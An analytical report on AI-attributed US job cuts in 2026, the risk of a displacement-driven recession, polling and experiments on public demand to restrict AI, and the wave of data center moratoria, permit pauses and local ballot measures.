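Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, 28% of the month's total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than a year earlier.

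Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same eleven months, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The fall is only partly reassuring, because more than half of it came from government, where cuts had been unusually high in 2025. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than the year before.

The AI figure is still small, averaging about 13,000 jobs a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. It is also volatile. November's count was more than 16 times October's, but AI's ability to replace people did not grow that much in a few weeks. One large plan can move a month's total. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030, so some of the job cuts announced that month may not happen for another four years.

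Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that the employers citing AI for job cuts now include consumer products makers and insurers, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November for all reasons, more than in any other month on record, including those of the 2008 financial crisis.

Employers have reasons to blame AI for more job cuts than it causes. Investors like to hear that a company is becoming more efficient, and "we are adopting AI" sounds better than "we hired too many people" or "our sales are falling." A company may also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, even though AI hasn't taken over anyone's work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) mentions a useful test from Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast, which is that a company's layoff plan should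 name the work that AI changes.

Employers can also understate AI's role in job cuts. Admitting that software has replaced people may anger customers, unions and politicians, so a company may call the cuts a restructuring instead. Challenger's count also leaves out jobs that employers quietly stopped filling, which is where the payroll study finds the effect.

*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss in California, which avoids the problem of employers' motives. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite related work by Hyman that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI. But graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits, so this method also misses people whom employers never hired.

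### How job loss could cause a financial shock

Displacement could cause a recession, the argument goes, because people who lose their pay buy less, and other companies then lose sales and cut staff too. Some of the unemployed stop paying their mortgages and other loans, and the lenders' losses make them more cautious about lending to anyone. Tax revenue falls just as more people need help. In the United States, taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supply more than 80% of federal revenue, so the government loses money when income moves from workers to companies.

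Citrini Research, an investment research firm, turned this argument into a story in early 2026. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is an imaginary report from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Companies in the story replace office workers with AI and use some of the savings to buy more AI, which replaces more workers. Many of the laid-off workers are well-paid homeowners with excellent credit, and they begin to default on mortgages that looked very safe.

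Economists and market analysts objected that the money a company saves on wages stays in the economy. The company can lower its prices, leaving customers more to spend elsewhere, or keep the money as profit, which its owners can spend or invest. Part of the savings goes to the AI provider, which buys chips and electricity.

Suppose a company replaces a worker who cost $100,000 a year with an AI service that costs $20,000. The worker, now living on benefits and savings, spends $40,000 less a year. Customers spend 90% of whatever they save from lower prices, owners spend 10% of any extra profit in the first year, and the AI provider spends everything it receives.

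| Change in yearly spending ($) | Company passes on half its savings in lower prices | Company keeps all its savings |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | −40,000 | −40,000 |
| Customers | +36,000 | 0 |
| Owners | +4,000 | +8,000 |
| AI provider | +20,000 | +20,000 |
| Total | +20,000 | −12,000 |

A layoff can therefore raise or lower total spending. Spending is more likely to fall if companies face little competition and keep their prices up, or if wealthy owners save most of the profit. Even if total spending rises, the laid-off worker may default on a mortgage because the gains go to other people.

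The critics also expect customers to spend their savings on things they couldn't afford before, creating new jobs, as happened after earlier waves of automation. Those jobs would help displaced workers less this time if AI could do them too, or if they needed skills that take years to learn.

Governments could also respond. Frank Flight, a strategist at Citadel Securities, argued that a lasting slump of this kind would require AI to replace nearly all labor while governments did nothing. Congress acted fast in the pandemic, passing more than $2 trillion of relief in March 2020, but the cause was obvious then and everyone felt it at once. A slow decline in hiring has no clear starting date, and legislators could argue for a year about whether AI was responsible. They also disagree about the remedy. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather use gains from AI to create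 jobs in caregiving and education than send people money, Irwin and Brown report.

Wages lost to AI are small so far. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) estimates that AI use costs 5.8 million workers a total of $28 billion a year, through slower pay growth rather than job losses. The payroll study, by contrast, finds fewer young workers but little effect on base pay. The four largest spenders' planned capital spending for 2026 is about 26 times that $28 billion. Much of it pays for imported equipment or goes to sites abroad, but AI investment is probably still adding far more to US spending than displacement takes away.

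The mortgage crisis in the Citrini story also depends on experienced, well-paid people losing their incomes, and the payroll records show no sign of that. The decline in employment is among people in their early twenties, who rarely have mortgages and account for little of the country's spending.

### What speed of job loss would be a shock

For comparison, the table below shows the rise in unemployment in past recessions. The last column converts each rise into additional unemployed people per month, assuming a labor force of 170 million, roughly the current US size.

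| Period | Unemployment rate | Months | Equivalent today, people a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 – June 1992 | 5.5% to 7.8% | 23 | 170,000 |
| March 2001 – June 2003 | 4.3% to 6.3% | 27 | 130,000 |
| December 2007 – October 2009 | 5.0% to 10.0% | 22 | 390,000 |
| February 2020 – April 2020 | 3.5% to 14.8% | 2 | 9.6 million |
| Citrini scenario, from November 2026 | 4.0% to 10.2% | 19 | 550,000 |

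A reasonable threshold for a shock is a rise in unemployment of one percentage point within a year, or about 140,000 more unemployed people each month. Unemployment rose at that pace in the two milder recessions. Displacement of 400,000 workers a month would match the rise in unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis, when falling incomes and failing loans made each other worse.

If the whole Burning Glass gap of 1.5 million jobs had opened after April 2023 and AI had caused all of it, the pace would be about 35,000 jobs a month, a quarter of the threshold. Unemployment would rise by even less, since many of those affected found other work. The Citrini scenario requires job losses at about 16 times the pace of this generous estimate.

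Displacement could accelerate quickly, however, because one improved model can reach thousands of employers at once. Humlum and Vestergaard note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A recession could also speed up displacement, because companies that are short of money look harder for ways to save on wages. A company that has learned to manage without a department may not rebuild it when sales recover.

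At its present slow pace, job displacement by AI is unlikely to cause a wave of loan defaults. But it can still seriously harm the people it affects, and public fear of job loss can grow long before unemployment does.

### Why AI companies might keep investing through a recession

An ordinary bust first shrinks the industry that disappointed investors, but AI would be selling well in a recession caused by AI displacing workers. Employers that replaced staff with AI would start buying it or buy more, so AI companies' revenue could rise while the rest of the economy contracted. Lenders would have good reason to finance more data centers, and laid-off electricians and builders would be easier to hire.

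A deep fall in consumer spending would still cut into the hyperscalers' retail and advertising income, leaving them less to spend on chips even as demand for AI grew. Frightened lenders might also lend less to all borrowers, as they did in 2008, including AI companies with full order books. AI scaling would then slow for lack of money even though AI was a commercial success.

Displacement would have to be severe to do that much damage. A milder displacement recession might leave AI companies with plenty of customers and investors, and only governments would have a strong reason to slow them down. An investment bust would instead cut AI spending without any new law, and politicians worried about the economy might try to revive that spending.

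## Polls and experiments: does fear for jobs produce demands for restriction?

Job losses could lead voters to push governments to restrict AI, but first people have to worry about AI, support a particular restriction and care enough to vote on it. Someone can think AI is bad for society, oppose a data center in their own town and still choose a senator based on grocery prices. News reports often don't distinguish between the three.

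Polls measure opinions but can't show what caused them. Survey experiments can identify causes by giving information to randomly chosen participants and comparing their answers with everyone else's. But reading a paragraph about automation is very different from losing a job. Voting studies measure how people acted after machines had arrived, though a vote for a candidate doesn't show which of the candidate's policies the voter wanted.

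### Worry about AI

A national Marquette Law School poll found that voters considered AI bad for society rather than good by 65% to 35%, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adult citizens in June and July, found that only 39% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next 10 years. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer choices. Marquette's shares add up to 100%, so undecided people apparently had to pick a side.

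White-collar workers are the most worried about their own jobs. In *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of them thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within 10 years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier waves of automation mostly threatened routine manual work.

People also tend to worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Someone who expects others to lose their jobs, but not to lose their own, may want the government to act but has less reason to base their vote on the issue.

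### Opposition to local data centers

Pollsters have asked many times whether people would accept a data center near their home.

| When | Poll | Who answered | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | YouGov | 1,000 people | 40 | 32 |
| March 2026 | Gallup | US adults | 27 | 71 |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg | 1,320 adult citizens | – | 61 |
| Published July 2026 | America Is All In | Americans | 35 | 44 |
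| November 2026 | NBC News exit poll | Midterm voters | – | 76 |

The YouGov figures come from Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) and the poll from America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, used different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't show that opposition collapsed between March and July. Gallup described the data centers as being built "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S.", and almost everyone gave an opinion. In the climate coalition's poll, 22% said they weren't sure.

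Annenberg's polls found that opposition to data centers rose from 49% to 61% in four months. This trend is more reliable than a comparison across pollsters because Annenberg repeated the same question. The share of people expecting AI to harm the country did not change over the same period, so growing fear of AI can't explain the rise, although existing fear may explain some of the opposition.

Opposition to data centers kept growing into the autumn. Paleologopoulos (2026), in *As Westfield data center permit vote looms*, reports that a UMass poll in September found national opinion souring. By November, opposition had spread across party lines. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, cites a CBS News exit poll in which 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats opposed having a data center nearby.

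Many of these people would accept the same data center somewhere else. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Opposition to a local data center is therefore weaker evidence of a wish to slow AI than it looks.

### Jobs, bills, water and distrust

Concern about jobs can lead people to support or oppose a data center, because it employs people but the AI it runs may replace workers. Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,512 US adults for the Pew Research Center in January and published the results in March as *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*. They asked how data centers affect local jobs and four other areas.

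| Effect of data centers on | Mostly bad (%) | Mostly good (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39 | 4 |
| Home energy costs | 38 | 6 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30 | 6 |
| Local jobs | 15 | 25 |
| Local tax revenue | 12 | 23 |

Local jobs were also the main reason to support a data center in the climate coalition's poll, where 39% put them among the three best reasons. In Westfield, Massachusetts, about a hundred tradesmen rallied in September for a planned data center, far outnumbering the residents who came to oppose it.

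But many people doubt that the jobs will come. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Virginia with 809 adults. Each participant imagined a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of home and wrote down what came to mind. One in three of those who imagined a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Of those who imagined a data center, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those comments were skeptical. If the groups were of equal size, only about six people were skeptical, so the comparison with warehouses is more informative than the number of skeptics.

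Fear that AI will take jobs is common when pollsters ask about it directly, but it is rarely the main reason people give. For *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), Verasight surveyed 1,000 people in May and let them choose several considerations from a list. The most common choice was higher energy or water prices (58.8%), followed by environmental harm (50.4%) and job losses from AI or automation (43.7%). In an October survey by the polling firm TrueDot, which Lundry cites, the leading worry was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid (15% each) and water use (13%).

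The reasons people give may not be the ones that shape their views. In the YouGov survey, about two-thirds expected a data center to raise electricity prices, but worries about quality of life, which can include noise and traffic, were twice as important as expected price increases in explaining who supported one. However, in a poll in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*, support for a local data center halved when the question added $10 to monthly energy bills. The YouGov survey is a year old, and bills have since become a much bigger political issue, so I would not rank bills below quality of life today.

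Many opponents also distrust the companies. Participants in the Virginia experiment rated data center developers as the most willing of the four kinds of builder to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor interviewed in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), also thinks anger at the power of technology companies was behind the vote. Some of the anger is at officials. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% named the data centers themselves.

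### Support for a specific restriction

Voters prefer conditions on data centers to a complete halt when a pollster offers both. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters for an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, 57% chose clear rules and 23% chose a moratorium on all new data centers. The wording favored the rules, since they included protection against higher bills and the moratorium offered only a halt.

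Local bans are more popular. In *The majority of N.J. voters don't want data centers in their towns*, Blackburn (2026) reports that 56% of New Jersey voters would support their own town trying to ban data centers, and 22% would oppose it. More than 80% wanted the state to set stricter energy standards and make large data centers build their own power supply. Developers could meet those demands by paying more, which would raise the cost of AI scaling without stopping it.

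None of these measures would directly protect a worker whom AI might replace. If a state stopped approving data centers, an accounting firm there could still use AI that runs on existing chips elsewhere. People who want to save jobs would have more reason to ask for limits on how employers use AI. Annenberg found that 68% think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but the question was too broad for us to know whether they have employers in mind.

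### Did data centers decide votes?

56% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress, and Democrats who had campaigned against the buildout won several governorships (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). But voters could name as many factors as they liked, and Lundry notes that 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89% said so of the cost of living.

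Far fewer people choose data centers when they can name only one issue. NBC's own October poll put the share at 3%, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). TrueDot also found 3%, with data centers ranked 14th of 15 issues.

TrueDot then tested how much the wording mattered by randomly splitting its 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how strongly the candidates' views on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "some" or "a lot". It first asked the other half whether those views had affected their choice at all, and only people who said yes got the follow-up. In that half, 33% reported any influence. If the NBC question inflated its result in the same proportion, the 56% would fall to about 32%. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and would benefit from a low number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss.

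Opposition to data centers often did not change how people voted. Most Republicans opposed a data center in their area and still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their opponents had turned against data centers too.

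That last possibility matters more for AI scaling than the dispute over what decided the election. An issue can change policy without changing who wins if both candidates take the popular side. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by August, candidates in both parties were running more and more ads against data centers. In November, voters backed restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures.

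### Telling people that machines may take their jobs

In 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang published "No Rage Against the Machines", an early set of three experiments in which she told American workers how automation threatened jobs and then asked about their policy views. The workers came to see automation as a bigger threat, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration did not change. Learning about automation did not reduce opposition to globalization or increase support for preparing workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that all three studies gave the same result.

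Zhang's result is good evidence that general information about automation does not redirect people's anger. It is weaker evidence about demands for restriction, because wanting a different trade policy is not the same as wanting to limit a technology.

Other experiments have found effects, but these vary. Golin and Rauh found in 2022 that information about automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on people's plans to retrain, according to *Beliefs about Bots* (2025). Arntz and colleagues gave people scientific findings about automation, which reduced their fears. How the information affected the policies they wanted depended on their prior beliefs. Some groups moved in opposite directions, so the average effect can be zero even when people's views change.

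*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment on generative AI with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom. Using the technology did not make participants feel more at risk, and they came to like it more, yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Greater fear can't explain that shift, so support for a stronger safety net is a poor measure of fear.

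The best evidence that fear for one's own job leads to demands for restriction comes from a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. Such videos are much more personal than national statistics. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that they affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

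Battiston and colleagues tested political messages. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would create jobs, some read that they would destroy jobs, and some read a balanced statement. A control group read no statement. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points.

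| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene from 64% in the control group to about 71%, but it didn't make people more willing to act. Support for particular policies, such as regulation and redistribution, rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one, so thinking about the subject may have increased support whether or not people were afraid. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

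The petitions were real ones on Change.org. Almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. Polls like Verasight's, in which 40% said they would sign a petition against a local data center, may overstate how many people would act, because saying yes to a pollster takes no effort.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have had good reason not to campaign on AI. American candidates were campaigning against data centers two years after the survey, but this doesn't refute the experiment, which tested statements about jobs and the economy. The successful campaigns of 2026 were largely about utility bills and data center construction. A real wave of layoffs might also affect people far more than reading three paragraphs attributed to a fictional politician.

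### How robots changed votes

The voting studies cover people who had much more to lose. In 2018, the economists Frey, Berger and Chen asked whether industrial robots had helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it had depended on before robots spread and how many robots those industries later installed.

Suppose carmakers across the country add 50 robots for every 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any. A county with 20% of its workers in carmaking has an exposure of 10 robots per 1,000 workers, while a county with 2% has an exposure of 1. The method uses industry-wide figures because a local factory may buy robots for reasons that also affect votes, such as a labor dispute.

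Support for Trump was higher in areas with more exposure to robots, even after controlling for trade and offshoring. The researchers calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure had not grown in the years just before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect from robots would have been enough to change the result.

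An area's election results don't show which residents changed their votes, so Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) used data on individuals in 13 Western European countries from 1999 to 2015. They estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, based on the person's background. They didn't use current jobs because a factory worker whom a robot had already replaced might now be a security guard and appear unaffected. They then measured each person's exposure to automation by combining these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. People with more exposure were more likely to support the radical right.

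The politicians who gained politically from robots promised to limit imports and immigration, and hardly anyone offered to limit robots. *Misattributed blame* offers one explanation. It argues that opposition to globalization has real economic origins, but that people who lose out economically often blame the wrong cause.

Another explanation is that politicians chose the target that divided their supporters least. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that economic nationalists agree about limiting imports but disagree about limiting automation, so a populist politician does better by talking about offshoring. Since voters can only choose among the candidates who run, someone who voted for a candidate promising tariffs in 2016 might also have supported a tax on robots.

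Towns could also do little about factory robots, because an owner can usually buy one without local approval. A data center needs land, electricity and often a public permit, so opponents of AI have a decision they can try to influence.

### Whether AI now gets the blame

Many Americans now blame AI for job losses. In the Verasight survey, more than two in five people connected a local data center with job losses from AI or automation. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which studies how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, cites research showing that people facing technological change may want to slow or regulate it, as well as receive compensation. Stanciuc reports that Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt against data centers "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

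There is less evidence that people who lose work to AI will blame AI. These polls survey the general public, and very few respondents have lost a job to AI. Older targets of blame, such as immigration and offshoring, also still draw strong reactions. In the NBC exit poll, 73% of voters called immigration enforcement a crucial or major factor, compared with 56% for AI and data centers. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Borwein and others in which automation and AI did less than offshoring to win support for candidates who promised to protect workers.

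Displacement is taking the form of reduced hiring, which could also hide its cause. An employer may tell a laid-off worker that AI was the reason, but a graduate who never gets an interview can't tell whether to blame AI, high interest rates or competition from abroad. A politician could plausibly blame any of the three.

If job losses become obvious, the politics could change faster than it did with robots. White-collar workers are the most worried about AI, and Americans with college degrees vote at higher rates than those without. White-collar workers could also join an existing movement against data centers, which has sympathetic candidates in both parties, although blocking a data center might not bring back their jobs.

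## Laws, permits and contracts: what has been restricted so far

Opponents of AI have won many more restrictions on data centers than on employers. Hundreds of US towns and counties have paused construction, and a few governors have done the same for whole states. Limits on replacing workers with AI exist mainly in a few union contracts.

### Blocked and delayed projects

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (2026), a report from Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition. That was about as much as in all of 2025.

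Local moratoria then multiplied. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, report 173 new ones in June 2026, up from 8 a year earlier, and more than 300 in total by the end of October. (Stan's total was higher, at more than 500 by July, perhaps because lists differ on whether to include permanent bans and expired pauses.) Some are short, as in Memphis, which chose a brief pause over a one-year moratorium (BDC Network, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) adds that governments increasingly act before anyone has proposed a data center, which means that many moratoria are not yet blocking a project.

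The $130 billion includes projects that are only late, which is one reason it does not measure lost compute. The industry measures a data center by the electricity it can draw, and one gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If a 1 GW site opens six months late, AI companies lose half a gigawatt-year of computing, unless they can install the same chips somewhere else in the meantime.

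Many announced projects would never have opened anyway. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that in April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of new connections, although Texas has never used more than about 85 GW at once. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts to investors and technology companies and considers 311 GW of that demand phantom. A developer can request power in several places while intending to build in only one, so a town that rejects one of these proposals may not reduce the world's compute at all.

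SemiAnalysis also disputes Sightline's finding that much of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. It argues that Sightline mainly tracks large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to slip. SemiAnalysis's forecast of how much capacity hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over the six months to June. Its forecast for buildings they rent changed by less than 5%.

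Opposition can still delay a serious project for years. Oracle planned to power Project Jupiter, its $165 billion campus in New Mexico, with on-site gas turbines. The application split the turbines into two plants and requested a limit for each just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators found that one of the plants could emit up to 521 tons. They ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments, and in April Oracle replaced the turbines with cleaner fuel cells.

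The fuel cells also needed a gas pipeline, but New Mexico refused to let it cross state land, and federal regulators then demanded a full review of alternative routes. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects the first power in 2029. Ordinary permit procedures caused this delay, without any moratorium.

### The first statewide pauses

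Maine's legislature approved what would have been the first statewide data center moratorium, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026. The moratorium would have had little effect on AI scaling, because developers planned less than 5 megawatts of capacity in the state. Maine's next governor, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

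New York instead went first on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on new data centers that need more than 50 MW, while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. More than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were then waiting for grid connections in the state, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that the order has delayed nearly 1 GW.

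Some New York legislators want to go further. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul's desk by early December. If she signs it, developers could face those rules after the pause ends.

Other governors hesitated to follow New York that summer, even though *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that most states already had at least one city or county with a pause. Oregon followed in October. Governor Tina Kotek had already stopped data center projects involving state land, and now asked the state environmental regulator to pause air and water-discharge permits as well, until July 1, 2027. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls this a de facto moratorium, meaning one without a law that bans construction.

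### Texas

SemiAnalysis expects Texas to provide almost 30% of the US capacity added in 2028, so a long pause there would matter much more than one in Maine. Governor Greg Abbott had welcomed the industry for years. In 2015 he signed a law giving large data centers a 20-year sales tax exemption, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development".

Texas Governor Greg Abbott changed course during his 2026 reelection campaign, after rural communities protested (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). In August he had ERCOT and the state's electricity regulators audit every data center seeking a grid connection, and he paused approvals to power up new large ones. On September 21 he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The extension also affected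 developers who planned to generate their own electricity, because a gas plant needs an air permit even if it never connects to the grid.

Some data center permits still went through after the September order. Two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks that followed (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state environmental agency said it was complying (Foxhall 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*), but its automated filing system had cleared some construction permits without staff review. *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (Sundeen 2026) reports that the agency then suspended the permits and shut the system down. Mesa puts the number of suspended approvals at 17.

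Abbott lost the election on November 3 to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the pause right after the vote. The agency was issuing permits again by November 16, eight weeks after he had told it to stop. ERCOT had collected answers from 433 of the 465 large electricity users in its audit but did not plan to publish its findings until December 10. One of the first new permits went to a roughly 750-megawatt gas plant for a $24 billion data center that SpaceX plans in south Texas.

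Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and wants another moratorium until the legislature passes protections for communities. The regular session ends on May 31, and most new laws would take effect on September 1. A moratorium that began on her first day could therefore last about four to seven and a half months, or less if she reached a deal with developers. Developers have until January to get permits, so the threat of a moratorium may speed up some projects. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expect the rush to make Democrats more determined to restrict data centers.

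Since winning, Hinojosa has said she doesn't hate data centers and wants a partnership that benefits Texans. Her demands include union labor on construction projects, proof that households won't pay more for power or water, and an end to the tax exemption. The exemption may disappear whatever happens to the moratorium, because 23 of the 31 state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, support a repeal bill. Repeal would make Texas data centers more expensive but wouldn't stop anyone from building them.

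### The November ballot measures

On November 3, voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on the subject. Bonatesta (2026) sorts the measures by type.

| Result | Measures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full bans | 5 |
| Approved | Partial bans | 12 |
| Approved | Six-month moratoria | 3 |
| Approved | Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
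| Approved | Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated | Non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Defeated | Rezoning or other help for data centers | 6 |

The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. A later count of 46 out of 47 adds six votes held before November 3, all of which went against data centers. Huq (2026), in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local*, wrongly attributes that count to election week alone. Residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on three more measures in December.

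These results represent the whole country less well than the score suggests, because measures usually reach the ballot where a project has already angered people. Nine of the 40 had no legal force. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and several towns there banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Such a ban would still exclude nearly every site large enough for training frontier models.

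Stanciuc reports that residents of Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 GW, approved an outright ban and removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. Officials elsewhere can learn from this even if their own towns hold no vote. The ban may not stop Meta, because American courts often let a developer finish a project if it had valid permits and had begun building before the ban.

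### Congress and federal preemption

States and local governments make most decisions about where to build data centers, so Congress would need unusual legislation to stop the buildout or protect it. A Senate bill, S.4214, would impose a national moratorium. According to *Resolved*, a guide for student debaters, it would cover expansions of existing sites as well as new ones. Without that provision, companies could keep adding buildings to campuses they already own.

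The bill's prospects are poor. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Supporters could introduce it again, but President Trump has mocked critics of data centers and would probably veto it. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Under federal preemption, a national law overrides state or local ones. Congress did this for cell towers with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which bars local governments from effectively prohibiting wireless service. A similar law for data centers would undo most of the restrictions described so far.

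The fight over federal preemption has mostly concerned state laws on AI models rather than data centers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules, but told them to exempt state laws on data centers, apart from general permitting reform. Members of Congress would also have trouble supporting preemption after so many of their voters rejected local data centers. The president can more easily offer federal land, where local zoning often doesn't apply.

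### How much capacity the restrictions delay

Banks and research firms have published very different estimates of the capacity at risk, largely because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Planned US capacity in states likely to restrict data centers | about 45% |
| UBS | US additions in 2028 at risk of a pause | about 30% |
| SemiAnalysis, October | Capacity under local moratoria that will probably be late | 2.3 of 21 GW |
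| SemiAnalysis, November | US capacity due from mid-2027 to mid-2028 that will be late | 5.8 GW |

The Goldman Sachs figure, which Stanciuc reports, is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. A state that restricts data centers might only require developers to pay for grid upgrades, and projects that already have permits could continue. The UBS figure, which Sean (2026) reports in *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*, is narrower, but capacity at risk of a pause may still open on time.

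In October, SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found that local moratoria would probably delay only three, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the moratoria covered the wrong site or permit, or would expire before the developer needed the approval. The delays would affect 2.3 GW, or 11% of the capacity in areas with moratoria. If that share applied to Goldman's 45%, about 5% of planned US capacity would be late. The true share could be higher, because a developer can't avoid a statewide freeze by moving to the next county.

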